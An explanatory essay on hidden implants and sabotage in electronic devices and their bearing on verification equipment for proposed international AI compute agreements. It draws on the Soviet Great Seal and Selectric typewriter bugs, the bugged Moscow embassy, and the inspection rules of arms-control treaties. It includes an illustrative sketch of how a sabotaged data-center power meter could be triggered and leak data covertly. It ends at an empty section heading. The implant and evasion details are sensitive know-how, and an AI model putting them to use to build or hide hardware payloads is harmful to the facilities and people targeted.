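# Hidden Sabotage in Electronic Devices and What It Means for Treaty Monitoring Equipment

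## What a host state fears from monitoring devices

A monitoring device is a sensor, camera, seal, meter or network tap that the parties to an agreement install so that one can check what the other is doing. The host is the state or operator whose facility contains the device, and the monitor is the party or agency that relies on its readings. Some papers on AI call them the "Prover" and "Verifier", terms borrowed from computer security. Nuclear inspectors have long used such devices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI with commentary, cites more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals in use for nuclear safeguards around the world.

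Researchers now propose similar equipment for data centers, which house the chips that companies use to train and run AI. A host would worry because the device comes from a rival, or passes through a rival's hands, and then stays for years in a building on which the host's economy and perhaps its defence depend. The worry has a basis, since governments have hidden microphones, malicious software and explosives in ordinary-looking equipment before. How much weight it deserves is harder to say, and depends a good deal on how such operations work in practice.

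### Why put devices in a data center at all

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a familiar arms control problem. A state that limits its own AI work while a rival carries on may fall behind and gain little safety, so it will want evidence that the rival is complying. Large-scale AI work can be checked physically because training or mass deployment of the biggest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. The monitor wants to know whether those chips did the work as the host declared it, and whether they did anything else.

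Visiting inspectors can answer part of this, but they don't stay on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through hardware, rates physical inspection as usable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Most of the detailed proposals therefore add equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, of which seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include measuring devices separate from the AI chips.

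The main devices are simple to describe:

- A power sensor measures how much electricity the chips draw, which gives a rough check on how hard they are working.
- A network tap reads or logs the data passing along a cable, either between chips or between the data center and the outside world.
- A camera shows whether anyone has added, removed or modified chips.
- A seal shows whether anyone has opened a door, a cabinet or a case.

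A host state would rather have international inspectors share the security cameras that data center operators already have than install their own, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inspectors would more likely install their own.

A host also takes a risk by refusing a device it distrusts, because it may then have to accept a much more intrusive inspection or shut its chips down. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the options left when states do not trust the monitoring of chips. They could give each other full visibility into every job the chips run. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the economic value of running AI.

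### Spying, disruption and destruction

Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, network taps or sensors could have hidden functions "for espionage or sabotage". A host would want to distinguish between two rather different kinds of sabotage.

Spying means taking information beyond what the agreement allows. The valuable information in an AI data center includes users' data, algorithms and, above all, model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model. Disruption means stopping or degrading the facility's work, for instance by cutting power to some servers or corrupting the data that passes between them. The host can usually recover by removing the device and starting again, but it loses time. Destruction means physically damaging equipment or harming people, which removing the device cannot undo.

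American intelligence agencies have considered how computer parts could be used for both spying and physical sabotage. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* (2019) drew on documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden, including a page from the agencies' internal wiki that goes through a computer part by part. The page lists network cards as good places from which to plant malicious software and steal information, and power supplies as parts that an attacker could set to destroy themselves, damage the motherboard, or start a fire or explosion. It assessed possible attacks and did not record actual operations.

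Engineers who study tampered chips classify the effects differently. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on locating malicious changes in chip designs, lists altered function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. It has no separate category for fire, which is reasonable for someone defending a circuit, but a host also has to consider what a fire could do to the room around it.

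The payload is the part of a hidden function that does the harm. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter from a 2009 study of American policy, explains that an attack on a computer needs a vulnerability, access to that vulnerability and a payload. Espionage needs the same three things and differs only in the payload, so the target may be unable to tell which of the two it has found. For example, if a host opened a sensor and discovered an undeclared radio, the radio might be there to send recordings out or to receive an order to shut the servers down. The host might protest and wait for an explanation in a calm year, but in a crisis it would probably assume sabotage.

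Watching how a device behaves is a much better defence against spying than against destruction. A spying payload has to collect information and get it out unnoticed, usually many times, whereas a destructive payload can do nothing until the day it acts.

### How a hidden function gets into a device

A device can be dangerous even if nobody sabotaged it. A flaw is a mistake in design or manufacture that an outsider may later discover and use. A backdoor is a way in that somebody built on purpose. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces a US commission's definition of it as "an intentionally designed vulnerability". The *backdoor* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is looser and covers any undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. Intention matters for a treaty because it determines whether a vulnerability is a violation or just something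 to repair. It is also the hardest part to prove, since a programmer who wants a backdoor can write something that looks just like a mistake.

An implant is hardware or software secretly added to a device to give it a hidden function. Comparing a suspect meter with a clean one should in principle expose a chip that a saboteur added to one batch, but it won't expose a backdoor in the original design, because the supposedly clean meter has it too. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, told The Intercept that only destructive testing against a known good reference could show that a server is truly clean, and that defining such a reference is "difficult to impossible".

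An implant can arrive by several routes. In interdiction, someone seizes a shipment on its way to the buyer, alters it and sends it on. Microsoft's *Guarding against supply chain attacks* (2020) notes that the saboteurs have to work quickly because a late delivery may raise suspicion. Attackers can also use bribery, threats or people posing as government officials to get devices altered at the factory. Microsoft considers this much harder than interdiction, and Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that it is highly risky for the attacker. However, tampering at the factory can affect a whole production run instead of one shipment.

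A front company avoids both problems, because the intelligence service secretly runs the business that makes the sale. Sodhi, Roscoe and colleagues (2025), in *Infiltration, Interdiction, and Other Covert Supply Chain Operations*, cite the shell companies behind the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024. (They use "interdiction" for any deliberate disruption of a supply chain, trade sanctions included. Writing on espionage generally keeps to the narrower meaning above.)

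According to the National Academies' chapter, an attacker may gain access to an important, well-guarded system only with great effort. A monitoring treaty grants that access in writing. But the host also knows which devices to distrust and can treat them as hostile from the first day, while someone who buys an ordinary router or pager gets no such warning. It is not obvious which effect is larger, and much of the historical record bears on that question.

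### Four questions to ask of every case

That record runs from listening devices in an embassy to explosives in pagers, and the cases have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them easier to compare:

1. How did the payload get in?
2. How did it escape inspection?
3. What triggered it? (A trigger is the signal, date or condition that activates a payload.)
4. What could it reach?

These make the cases easier to compare. They are not an established framework, but they overlap with the National Academies' list and with chip engineers' distinction between trigger and payload.

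An imaginary power meter illustrates the questions. It is about the size of a paperback and sits on the cable that feeds one rack of AI servers. It contains a current sensor, a small processor with its software, and a power supply. The agreement allows it to send the monitor one reading a minute.

The monitor's own engineers could have put a payload in the meter when they built it. Even a host that fully trusts the monitor's good faith has a reason to look inside, because a third country could have intercepted the processors on their way to the assembly plant, or a technician could have swapped the whole unit during a repair.

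Before installation, the host's staff would presumably connect the meter to a known load to check that it reads correctly, but a correct reading would not rule out sabotage. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a presentation from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, Tolk (2007) warns that performance testing will not detect a "hidden switch", which lets an adversary make equipment work properly during tests and differently in real use. Tolk was concerned with false readings, but equipment with a switch that turned on a spying function would pass the same test. *TrojanLoC* describes the equivalent in chips, where the designer of a malicious circuit picks a trigger so rare that ordinary testing is unlikely to set it off.

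The meter's trigger might be a date or a radio signal. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring devices off the internet, partly so that the monitor cannot easily send a message to many of them at once. This would help, but a power meter must still take in the current it measures. Someone who rented time on the servers could run jobs that made the load rise and fall in a prearranged pattern, which could serve as the trigger. Other changes in load on a busy rack might mask the pattern, but the host would need to check whether they do.

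The damage a sabotaged meter could do depends partly on its wiring. A meter clamped around the outside of the cable can measure the current but cannot interrupt it. If the current flows through the meter, a hidden relay could cut power to the rack, and identical meters on every rack could shut down the whole building at once. With either wiring, the meter's own electronics could overheat, or an explosive in its casing could go off.

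The narrow reporting channel protects against spying by limiting how much stolen data the meter can send. Suppose the last four binary digits of each reading are noise that nobody checks, and a hidden program replaces them with stolen data. At one reading a minute, that leaks 4 bits a minute, or 720 bytes a day. A 256-bit encryption key would take 64 minutes to send, and a one-terabyte file of model weights would take nearly four million years. The meter would also have to obtain the key first, and it is attached to a power cable, not a data cable.

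A hidden program that would be a nuisance in the meter could be disastrous in a network tap, because the host's data runs straight through the tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), which proposes a tap at the data center's edge, therefore requires that the monitor receive only hashes (short fingerprints of the data that do not reveal its contents) and that the host be able to confirm this.

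### Why the two sides' needs conflict

Certification gives the host confidence that a device is safe and reveals only the information the parties agreed to share. Authentication gives the monitor confidence that the device reports accurately and that nobody has altered it. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a 2019 Sandia paper, Brotz says both processes must show that the equipment does everything the parties agreed to and nothing more.

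*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains why a shared test and a joint inspection of the meter are not enough. Satisfying either party alone is fairly straightforward, but both want to be the last to have the device in their possession. If the host takes the meter apart just before installation, the monitor has to wonder what changed. An adjustment that made it read ten percent low could hide a good deal of forbidden computing. If the monitor instead guards against tampering by delivering the meter in a sealed case that no one may open, the host has to install a rival's device that it cannot inspect.

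The two sides also need different degrees of assurance. MacArthur and colleagues write that the host requires total confidence and the monitor "appropriate" confidence, though either can veto a design. The difference makes sense for a data center, where a monitor with cameras, taps and several kinds of sensor can tolerate some doubt about one meter, but a host needs to be sure the meter won't start a fire.

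American nuclear laboratories developed a procedure for this problem that combines joint design with random selection among identical units. Buying the meter from a shop in a neutral country would be simpler but would not solve the problem. Under Brotz's rule, the last party to have had sole control of a piece of equipment counts as its provider, regardless of who made it.

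## Soviet implants in the US embassy in Moscow, 1945 to 1985

American diplomats in Moscow always had good reason to think that the Soviet Union was listening. Visitors to the ambassador's residence were once given cards warning that the KGB, the Soviet security service, monitored every room and employed all the staff. Congressman Henry Hyde quoted the card in an account of American carelessness (Hyde (1990), in *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*). Soviet technicians still hid listening devices in a wooden carving, in 16 typewriters and in the frame of an eight-storey office building. A country that hosts a rival's monitoring devices would also have reason to suspect them, so it matters why suspicion helped so little in Moscow.

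### A microphone with no battery

On 4 August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador, Averell Harriman, a carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in the ambassador's residence, Spaso House, until 1952, when American technicians found a microphone inside.

The CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* explains that the device had no battery or wires, so it could have kept working almost indefinitely. Soviet operators in a car parked outside aimed a high-frequency radio beam at the house. Inside the carving, voices moved a thin diaphragm in a metal cavity, which changed how the cavity reflected the beam, and a receiver outside turned those changes back into speech. Because the beam both powered and activated the device, the carving gave out no signal when the beam was off, and a search for transmissions could succeed only while someone was listening. George Kennan, the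 ambassador in 1952, wrote that standard detection equipment found nothing. The technicians tried again in case their methods were out of date.

American officials kept the discovery quiet until 1960, when they showed the carving to the UN Security Council and said they had recovered more than 100 similar devices from US buildings in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. In 1964 the US ambassador noticed that the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, seemed to know what people had been saying in the embassy. A few months later, Americans found 40 microphones in the embassy walls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Spying Game Returns With an Old-Fashioned Bug*.

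The United States bugged Soviet buildings too. After the discovery at Spaso House, the CIA worked with the Dutch security service and a Dutch radar laboratory on a similar device to bug the Soviet ambassador's office in The Hague. The laboratory produced five versions between 1955 and 1962. In April 1987 Soviet officials held a press conference to show that Americans had bugged the Soviet embassy in Washington. Specialists have since identified one of the bugs as the Dutch laboratory's work.

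### How the typewriter implant worked

In 1983 French intelligence told the United States that it had found a Soviet bug in one of France's coding machines, according to *Accelerating Transformation*, a chapter of a State Department history of diplomatic security. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts those of other countries, reasoned that if the KGB went to such lengths against France, it would surely do the same to the United States. In its response, Project GUNMAN, the NSA eventually found implants in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters, 13 at the Moscow embassy and three at the consulate in Leningrad, now St Petersburg.

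The NSA's historian Sharon Maneki gives the fullest account in *Learning from the Enemy* (2012). She writes that the NSA could not tell from the tip where to look, because the foreign embassy's bug was not in a typewriter and was very different from the ones in the Selectrics.

Most typewriters of the time swung a separate metal arm against the ribbon for each letter. A Selectric had a single ball with all the characters on its surface, which turned and tilted to bring the right one to the paper. Each key moved its own combination of six small metal levers, and the combination set the position of the ball. IBM had in effect built a six-bit mechanical code into the machine, and the Soviet engineers found a way to read it. Maneki and the Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug* between them describe the steps:

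1. Technicians replaced the six levers with non-magnetic copies that had a strong magnet in the tip.
2. They also replaced a metal support bar under the keyboard with a hollow one that looked the same. It contained six magnetic sensors, some circuits and a transmitter.
3. When a typist pressed a key, the levers moved and the sensors registered which magnets had moved with them.
4. The circuits compressed the result to four bits and stored up to eight characters in this form.
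5. When the store was full, the transmitter sent the contents to a listening post nearby in a very short radio burst, at around 30, 60 or 90 megahertz.

Four bits allow only 16 combinations, and a Selectric had at least 44 character keys, so some characters had to share a code. Crypto Museum's guess is that the commonest letters each had their own code and the rarer ones shared. The implant also missed spaces, backspaces and hyphens. None of this mattered very much, because NSA analysts worked out that the Soviets could probably recover the text from the laws of probability, much as a person can read an English sentence with the spaces taken out. (The State Department's history says the bugs picked up the sound of the keys. An NSA engineer who helped take one apart told Maneki that they relied on neither sound nor timing.)

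The implants could give the Soviets valuable text before it was encrypted, even though typewriters weren't especially secret equipment. The embassy kept its coding machines under guard, but a security engineer recalled that staff prepared nearly every telegram on an IBM typewriter before carrying it to the communications center.

Soviet engineers went on improving the design, and the NSA identified five generations. Three ran on batteries and two on mains power. Crypto Museum lists when the 16 machines arrived:

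| Date supplied | Place | Machines | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | Battery |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | Battery |
| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | Battery |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | Mains |
| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | Mains |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | Battery |
| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | Mains |

The NSA found the first typewriter implant in July 1984, almost eight years after the first delivery. Maneki calls the typewriters a lucrative source for the Soviets, but nobody could establish how much the Soviets learned. The State Department destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not determine who had used which machine.

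### Why inspection failed for eight years

American teams swept the embassy for radio signals, but much of their equipment dated from the 1950s. The implants' bursts were too short for it to register and came only when somebody was typing. The Soviet engineers had also chosen frequencies in the same bands as their own television stations, whose strong signals masked the weak bursts. The Soviets could switch the implants off by remote control when they knew an inspection team was in the area.

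The teams also used nonlinear detectors, which transmit a radio signal and pick up the harmonics (multiples of the original frequency) that electronic components return even when switched off. The implant had a filter that suppressed those harmonics. Maneki concludes that its designers must have known how American teams worked. She says newer spectrum analyzers might have caught the bursts, but only with some luck, since the typewriter and the bug would both have had to be on while the analyzer was tuned to the right range.

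The best chance to catch the implants came in 1978. Inspectors found an antenna hidden in an embassy chimney but could not work out what it was for. Crypto Museum notes that it was the right length for 60 and 90 megahertz, two of the implants' bands. That year a technician also examined the typewriters. He assumed that any bug would draw power from the machine, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the start capacitor, which helps the motor start. He found nothing because the implants of that time ran on batteries and left those parts unaltered.

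That is Maneki's explanation, but it doesn't quite fit her own delivery dates, which put one mains-powered implant in Moscow by November 1977. Either the inspector didn't examine that machine or he missed the change to mains power. In either case, he looked only where he expected a bug and didn't examine the rest of the typewriter. A security officer recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that nobody understood the 1978 find until 1984.

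The Soviets controlled the city around the embassy, including its television stations and the places where they could put a listening post. A foreign monitor would find it much harder to keep a receiver near a data center, because the data center's host would be on home ground. Even so, the host could not rely on sweeps alone if the monitor knew what sweep equipment the host used and when.

### Taking everything out

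President Reagan approved the NSA's plan in February 1984. The agency would replace almost everything in the embassy that plugged into a wall and examine the old equipment at its headquarters in Maryland, rather than search the embassy again. Staff had 100 days to prepare and deliver the replacements.

The NSA had trouble knowing what a clean unit looked like, the same problem Joe FitzPatrick raised about servers. The embassy had no central inventory, and its diagrams often did not match the equipment it had received. The embassy also needed 250 new typewriters, but the NSA could get only 50, so it replaced the ones in the most sensitive offices.

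About ten tons of equipment went into the embassy and 11 tons came out. Some 25 people, many of them working in trailers, then examined the equipment that had come out. They inspected each item by eye, X-rayed it and compared the X-ray with a known standard. They began with the coding machines, where many of them expected to find a bug, and got to the typewriters later. On the evening of 23 July, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw a mass of circuits near the keyboard.

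The technician's colleagues still spent part of the next morning arguing about what he had found, because some typewriters had an electronic memory that could account for extra circuits. They were persuaded because so many of the circuits were inside a metal bar that looked like a single solid piece to the naked eye. The technician said he had been lucky, and that after so many hours of looking at X-rays he could easily have missed the implant. It had a coil because it ran on mains power. Soviet engineers no longer had to deal with flat batteries, but the change had altered the part that American inspectors were inclined to check.

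Six of the 44 typewriters that came back from Moscow had implants. The NSA took bugged and clean machines apart side by side, photographed the differences and trained people from other agencies to recognise them. Those inspectors then found seven more bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy and three in Leningrad. Field inspection, which had failed in 1978, worked in 1984 because the NSA had already dissected an implant in a laboratory and could tell inspectors exactly where to look.

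In Moscow, 13 of roughly 250 typewriters contained implants, or about one in twenty. The officer in *The Foreign Service Journal* explained that the Soviets couldn't control where a machine would end up in the building, so they bugged as many as they could. Someone who opened five typewriters at random would have found no implants about three times in four, even knowing what to look for.

### Half an hour in Soviet customs

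Nobody established for certain how the implants got into the typewriters. Maneki reports that Soviet intelligence most likely installed them while Soviet customs held the typewriters, and that there was no sign of an American accomplice. The State Department's account supports this. Its rules required an American escort for such equipment, but the typewriters travelled unescorted through ordinary channels, and one spent a night in Soviet customs.

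NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour. Crypto Museum puts the time at less than an hour, including unpacking and repacking. Installation was quick because the hollow bar and magnetic levers had been prepared in advance and only had to replace the originals. Crypto Museum also suggests that the KGB may have targeted typewriters modified to reduce stray electronic emissions, since the modifications would have marked them as machines for sensitive work.

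The Soviet Union controlled the border, so it could intercept shipments to the embassy, and a day's delay hardly mattered. A monitoring device sent from abroad would also pass through the host country's customs, where the host could alter it, putting the monitoring party at risk. The host would worry about what had been done to the device before it reached the border.

The NSA assumed that the Soviets would try to tamper with the replacement equipment as well, and protected it in several ways:

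- Before shipment, staff tested, X-rayed and disassembled every item. They recorded any oddities, to have something to compare it with when it came back for periodic checks.
- They coated some components with a material that would show if anyone had disturbed them, and sealed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviet Union could not reproduce.
- They packed the boxes in crates and wrapped the crates in burlap, which marked them as diplomatic cargo exempt from Soviet customs inspection. The staples and the seals had microscopic markings that a forger was unlikely to copy correctly.
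- Light sensors in the trailers recorded the dates when anyone opened a door.
- Two security-cleared couriers travelled with the equipment to Frankfurt, where American personnel guarded it in a warehouse until it could go on to Moscow in stages.

After the first day of deliveries, the Soviets shut off power to the embassy elevator, saying it needed maintenance, and most of the equipment had to be carried up and down the stairs. NSA staff put alarms in the attic where the equipment was kept overnight. As far as the agency could tell, nobody tampered with any of it on the way in or out.

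How much the seals and coatings helped is unclear. The NSA had also kept the operation secret, and deliveries to the embassy were normal in spring, so the Soviets may never have tried to tamper with the equipment. The measures would also have been useless if nobody had checked them. Maneki describes an NSA chemist who visited a US Navy ship in 1984 and asked about the secret keys for its coding equipment. The custodian told the chemist that the keys' protective bags were very good for storing fish bait. He had taken all the keys out of their tamper-proof canister at once, although each was supposed to stay there until the day it was needed.

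The Soviets were stricter with their own typewriters and did not let staff use electric ones for classified work. They sent manual typewriters for that work from Moscow to their embassies only in diplomatic pouches, and embassy staff kept them in sealed containers between uses.

### A building made by the other side

The new embassy was a bigger problem than the typewriters. In 1972, after long negotiations, the two governments agreed on terms for new embassies in Moscow and Washington. In each city, the host country would supply the materials and build the foundations and structure. The United States laid the cornerstone of its Moscow embassy in September 1979.

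The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares how the two sides managed their building sites. In Washington, the Soviets used only concrete poured on site, where their own staff could watch. In Moscow, the Americans accepted precast components that Soviet workers had made elsewhere with no American present. The Soviets had about 30 people supervising 100 American workers, while the Americans had 20 to 30 supervising 600 to 800 Soviet workers, or one for every 20 to 40. The Americans also labelled nearly every office by name on their blueprints, which showed the builders where the sensitive rooms would be, whereas the Soviets wrote little more than "office area" on theirs.

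Hyde recounts that a KGB defector, Victor Sheymov, warned the Americans in 1980 that the KGB planned to fill the structure with devices, and urged them to stop work. Independent confirmation came in 1982. But American intelligence agencies believed they could neutralise whatever bugs they found, and work continued until August 1985, when the United States locked the Soviet workers out. Former defense secretary James Schlesinger, who led an inquiry, told the Senate in 1987 that this confidence had rested on an outdated belief in American technical superiority. His investigators still did not understand how the Soviet system worked.

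The official descriptions of what they found give little detail because much of it was classified. The Senate committee called it the most massive bugging operation in history. The GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a report from Congress's auditors, described the building as "permeated" with eavesdropping devices. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) gives more detail. It describes steel reinforcing rods that Soviet workers had altered to act as transmitters, bugs at the joints between steel beams, and a bow-tie-shaped power source inside a wall. The workers had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete. A nonlinear detector responds to a diode as it would to a bug, so each piece of junk could waste the searchers' time and leave them less sure of what they had found.

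Searches couldn't establish whether the building was secure, and in 1987 the Senate committee recommended demolishing it, writing that there would always be "a significant level of doubt" about working securely there. By then the government had spent about $23 million of the building's $65 million budget. The GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987) found that Congress had appropriated $192 million for the whole complex, including housing, which the State Department had expected to cost between $75 million and $100 million. Security, bad materials, delays and design corrections all contributed to the increase. In 1990 the State Department estimated that demolishing and rebuilding the office block would cost $270 million. The alternatives it had considered ranged from $222 million to $336 million.

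In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, the head of the KGB, called in the US ambassador, Robert Strauss, and gave him the plans for the bugging and some of the devices. Strauss thought the gesture was sincere, but he told Bakatin that if he tried to use the building, people would assume the KGB had given up three-quarters of the bugs and kept the rest secret. Bakatin had no way to prove otherwise. A monitor that handed over the complete design of a sensor would also be unable to prove that it had hidden nothing, unless the host could check the design against the actual device.

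The Americans eventually decided to rebuild part of the building. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, Russia agreed in 1992 that Americans could finish it with American materials and to an American design, and Congress appropriated $240 million. Contractors with top secret clearance took the eight-storey block down to the sixth-floor slab, then added four new floors and a penthouse. Armed American guards escorted the materials into Russia from Finland. The building opened in May 2000, and Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the total cost at more than $370 million. The embassy used the new upper floors for sensitive work and the lower floors, which Soviet workers had built, for public business and other work that needed little secrecy.

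## How US–Soviet treaties handled the other side's equipment, 1987 to 2026

In 1987, the year a Senate committee recommended demolishing the bugged embassy building in Moscow, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that let each side bring its own instruments to the other's missile sites. Neither government had become more trusting about equipment. They negotiated who could open a device, when, and who had to be watching, and the same questions came up in three later agreements:

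- The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.
- A 1990 protocol set out how to check the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.
- START, signed in 1991, reduced long-range nuclear weapons.
- New START, signed in 2010, took over from START.

The treaty texts are good evidence of what a wary host will accept, but much weaker evidence that the procedures would have caught a well-hidden payload.

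### An X-ray machine at Votkinsk

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors brought their own equipment. The host's officials examined it at the airport every time it entered the country, with the inspectors present, to satisfy both sides that it could be used only for the inspection. If an item failed, the officials impounded it until the inspectors went home. Equipment that stayed behind between visits was kept in tamper-proof containers in a secure room that neither side could enter alone, an arrangement known as joint custody.

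The INF Treaty came into force on 1 June 1988, and inspections ended on 31 May 2001, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Most inspections were short visits, but each side also kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains why measuring missiles was not enough for the American inspectors at Votkinsk, in Russia. The plant had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the permitted SS-25, which was similar but slightly larger, so the Soviets could in theory have hidden an SS-20 inside an SS-25.

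The Americans therefore installed CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that could image the inside of a closed missile canister as it left the plant. Soviet officials objected that it could collect more information about the SS-25 than the treaty allowed. In March 1990 they moved missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them. The two governments then agreed on how the machine would operate, and the inspectors began using it.

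The CargoScan dispute was about spying, and about a function the Americans had openly declared. A host can negotiate limits on a declared function, such as which part of a missile the machine may scan, but not on a payload it doesn't know about.

### Two sets of equipment for nuclear tests

The 1990 protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty has the most detailed rules. Here, the host is the country carrying out a nuclear test, and the monitor is the country measuring how powerful the explosion is.

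In one method of measuring a nuclear explosion's yield, the monitor's staff put cables down a hole very close to the explosive. The cables recorded how far the shock wave had travelled at each moment, and the monitor could calculate the yield from that. But cables so close to the explosion might also pick up signals that revealed something about the weapon's design.

The monitor first had to give the host a sample set of its equipment to examine, along with a complete inventory, operating instructions, technical specifications and electrical diagrams. The host had up to 45 days to approve the set or to say in writing which characteristics it found unacceptable. It could object on grounds of intrusiveness, safety, security or containment (keeping the explosion's products underground). If it did, the monitor could submit a modified version. Everything the monitor brought for an actual test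 had to have the same components and specifications as the approved equipment.

The host therefore had a reference for checking later deliveries, unlike the NSA when it began examining typewriters from Moscow. However, the monitor had supplied the reference, so a backdoor in the original design would have been in every unit, including the reference. The list of documents also omits the code that ran on the monitor's computers. This omission mattered less in 1990 than it would for a modern sensor, which depends on software for almost everything it does.

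For the test itself, the protocol required two identical sets of the equipment that mattered most: the sensing cables, the recording stations and their computers, the devices that produced a timing signal, and the command station. For most other equipment, including seismic sensors far from the test site, the monitor could choose to bring one set or two. Where there were two, the procedure was as follows:

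1. The monitor delivers both sets to an agreed airport in sealed containers. For the equipment that must come in duplicate, the deadline is at least 45 days before installation of the cables begins.
2. The host chooses one set of each type of equipment for use and adds its own seals to the monitor's.
3. The monitor's seals come off the other set with both sides present. The host may then keep that set for up to 30 days and examine it with nobody from the monitor there.
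4. The host guards the chosen set and takes it to the test site. The monitor's staff may travel with it and check their seals.
5. At the site, each side checks and removes its own seals while the other watches. The monitor's staff then take control of the equipment.

Before choosing a set of sensing cables, the host's staff took an extra step. With the monitor watching, they mixed the two sets together and divided the pieces at random into two new sets. For everything else, the text specifies only that the host "shall choose". The nuclear laboratories' method of random selection is based on the same idea, that a saboteur should not know which unit will be used.

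Suppose a monitor hid a payload in one of two recording stations. If it could not predict the host's choice, the payload was equally likely to go to the test site or to the host's engineers. Rigging both stations would guarantee that a payload reached the site, but it would also guarantee the host a rigged station to examine for 30 days. The host would still have to find the payload, and it could not take the electronics apart beyond repair because it had to return the set in the condition in which it arrived. It could, however, cut as much as 150 metres of cable from the set it was examining.

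The second set also protected the monitor. If the monitor brought only one set, the host could open it and examine it alone for up to 30 days before handing it over for use. The monitor's team leader then had a few days to certify that it worked or report damage, but this check could miss skilled sabotage that left the equipment working. With two sets, the host never had private access to the inside of the equipment that went into use. This eased the conflict MacArthur and colleagues describe over who has the device last.

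If the host found something that did not match the approved design, the monitor's staff had to remove the item while the host watched. Both sides sealed it, and it stayed in storage at a place the host chose until the monitoring ended, after which the host returned it. A monitor caught with a hidden transmitter would have lost the use of it, and presumably much goodwill, but would have recovered the hardware.

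### What the host could block and erase

Even with approved equipment, the monitor's staff had to install an "anti-intrusiveness device" on every cable between the measuring hole and their recording station. The device interrupted any signal unrelated to the yield. The host supplied these devices from models that both sides had approved. Until the final rehearsal, each side could test the devices but could handle them only while the other side watched. Once everyone left the area before the explosion, only the host could trigger them.

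The host thus had its own switch on the monitor's cable. A data center operator could ask for something similar on the line that carries a sensor's readings out of the building. It would protect against spying even if the operator never found the implant, but it would not stop an implant from starting a fire.

After the test, both sides went into the recording station together. The monitor's staff made two identical copies of the data, the host picked one, and the monitor kept only the other. The host could then examine the used equipment alone for another 30 days. It could also wipe the memories before returning the equipment, because erasing stored information does not count as damage under the protocol. A hidden program that had recorded extra information would have needed another way to get it to the monitor.

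The two countries negotiated the protocol carefully but had very little chance to use it. It took effect in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet nuclear test, and the United States stopped testing in September 1992.

### Radiation detectors under START

START had a longer working life, from December 1994 to December 2009. Its basic rule, in the State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, was much like the INF rule. The host examined equipment in the inspectors' presence each time it entered the country, and could impound any item that could perform functions "unconnected with the requirements" of the inspection. If the inspectors disagreed, both sides recorded their views in a joint document and could take the matter to a joint commission or to diplomats. The impounded item stayed in joint custody and left the country with the inspectors,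 unless the host reversed its decision.

The inspectors also needed neutron detectors, to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear really were. The State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* describes a more thorough examination for these. Before the first such inspection, the monitor had to give the host one of nearly every item in the kit, "for purchase or examination". The host then had 30 days to decide whether to permit that model. A host that bought the sample could presumably take it apart. But the monitor chose the sample, and a monitor hiding a payload in other units would have supplied a clean one.

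The host therefore also examined the sets that inspectors would use. It had five days at the airport to take each one partly apart and study it without damaging it, while the inspectors watched. The inspectors could then check that the detectors still worked. Afterwards the sets went into joint custody, in tamper-proof containers that the inspectors supplied. Each airport could hold up to three sets.

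When a team arrived for an inspection, it checked the containers and chose a set. If all the containers showed signs of tampering, the team could use a spare set it had brought, once the host had examined that too. Before use, the inspectors held a small neutron source against the detector to check that its sensitivity was within 15 percent of the value measured in the laboratory. This test would reveal a broken detector or a crude alteration, but not a hidden switch of the kind Tolk warned about.

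The measurement showed inspectors only whether a count was above or below a threshold. The rules did not allow them a detailed spectrum that might describe a warhead. To set the threshold, the host's escort took two background readings away from the object, averaged them and added four times the square root of the average. Random variation in such a count is roughly its square root, so the margin allowed for chance. With a background of 400 counts, the threshold was 400 + 4 × 20, or 480. If a cruise missile declared non-nuclear gave an average above the threshold at any of up to four points, the inspectors could look further.

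### Cameras and sensors at the factory gates

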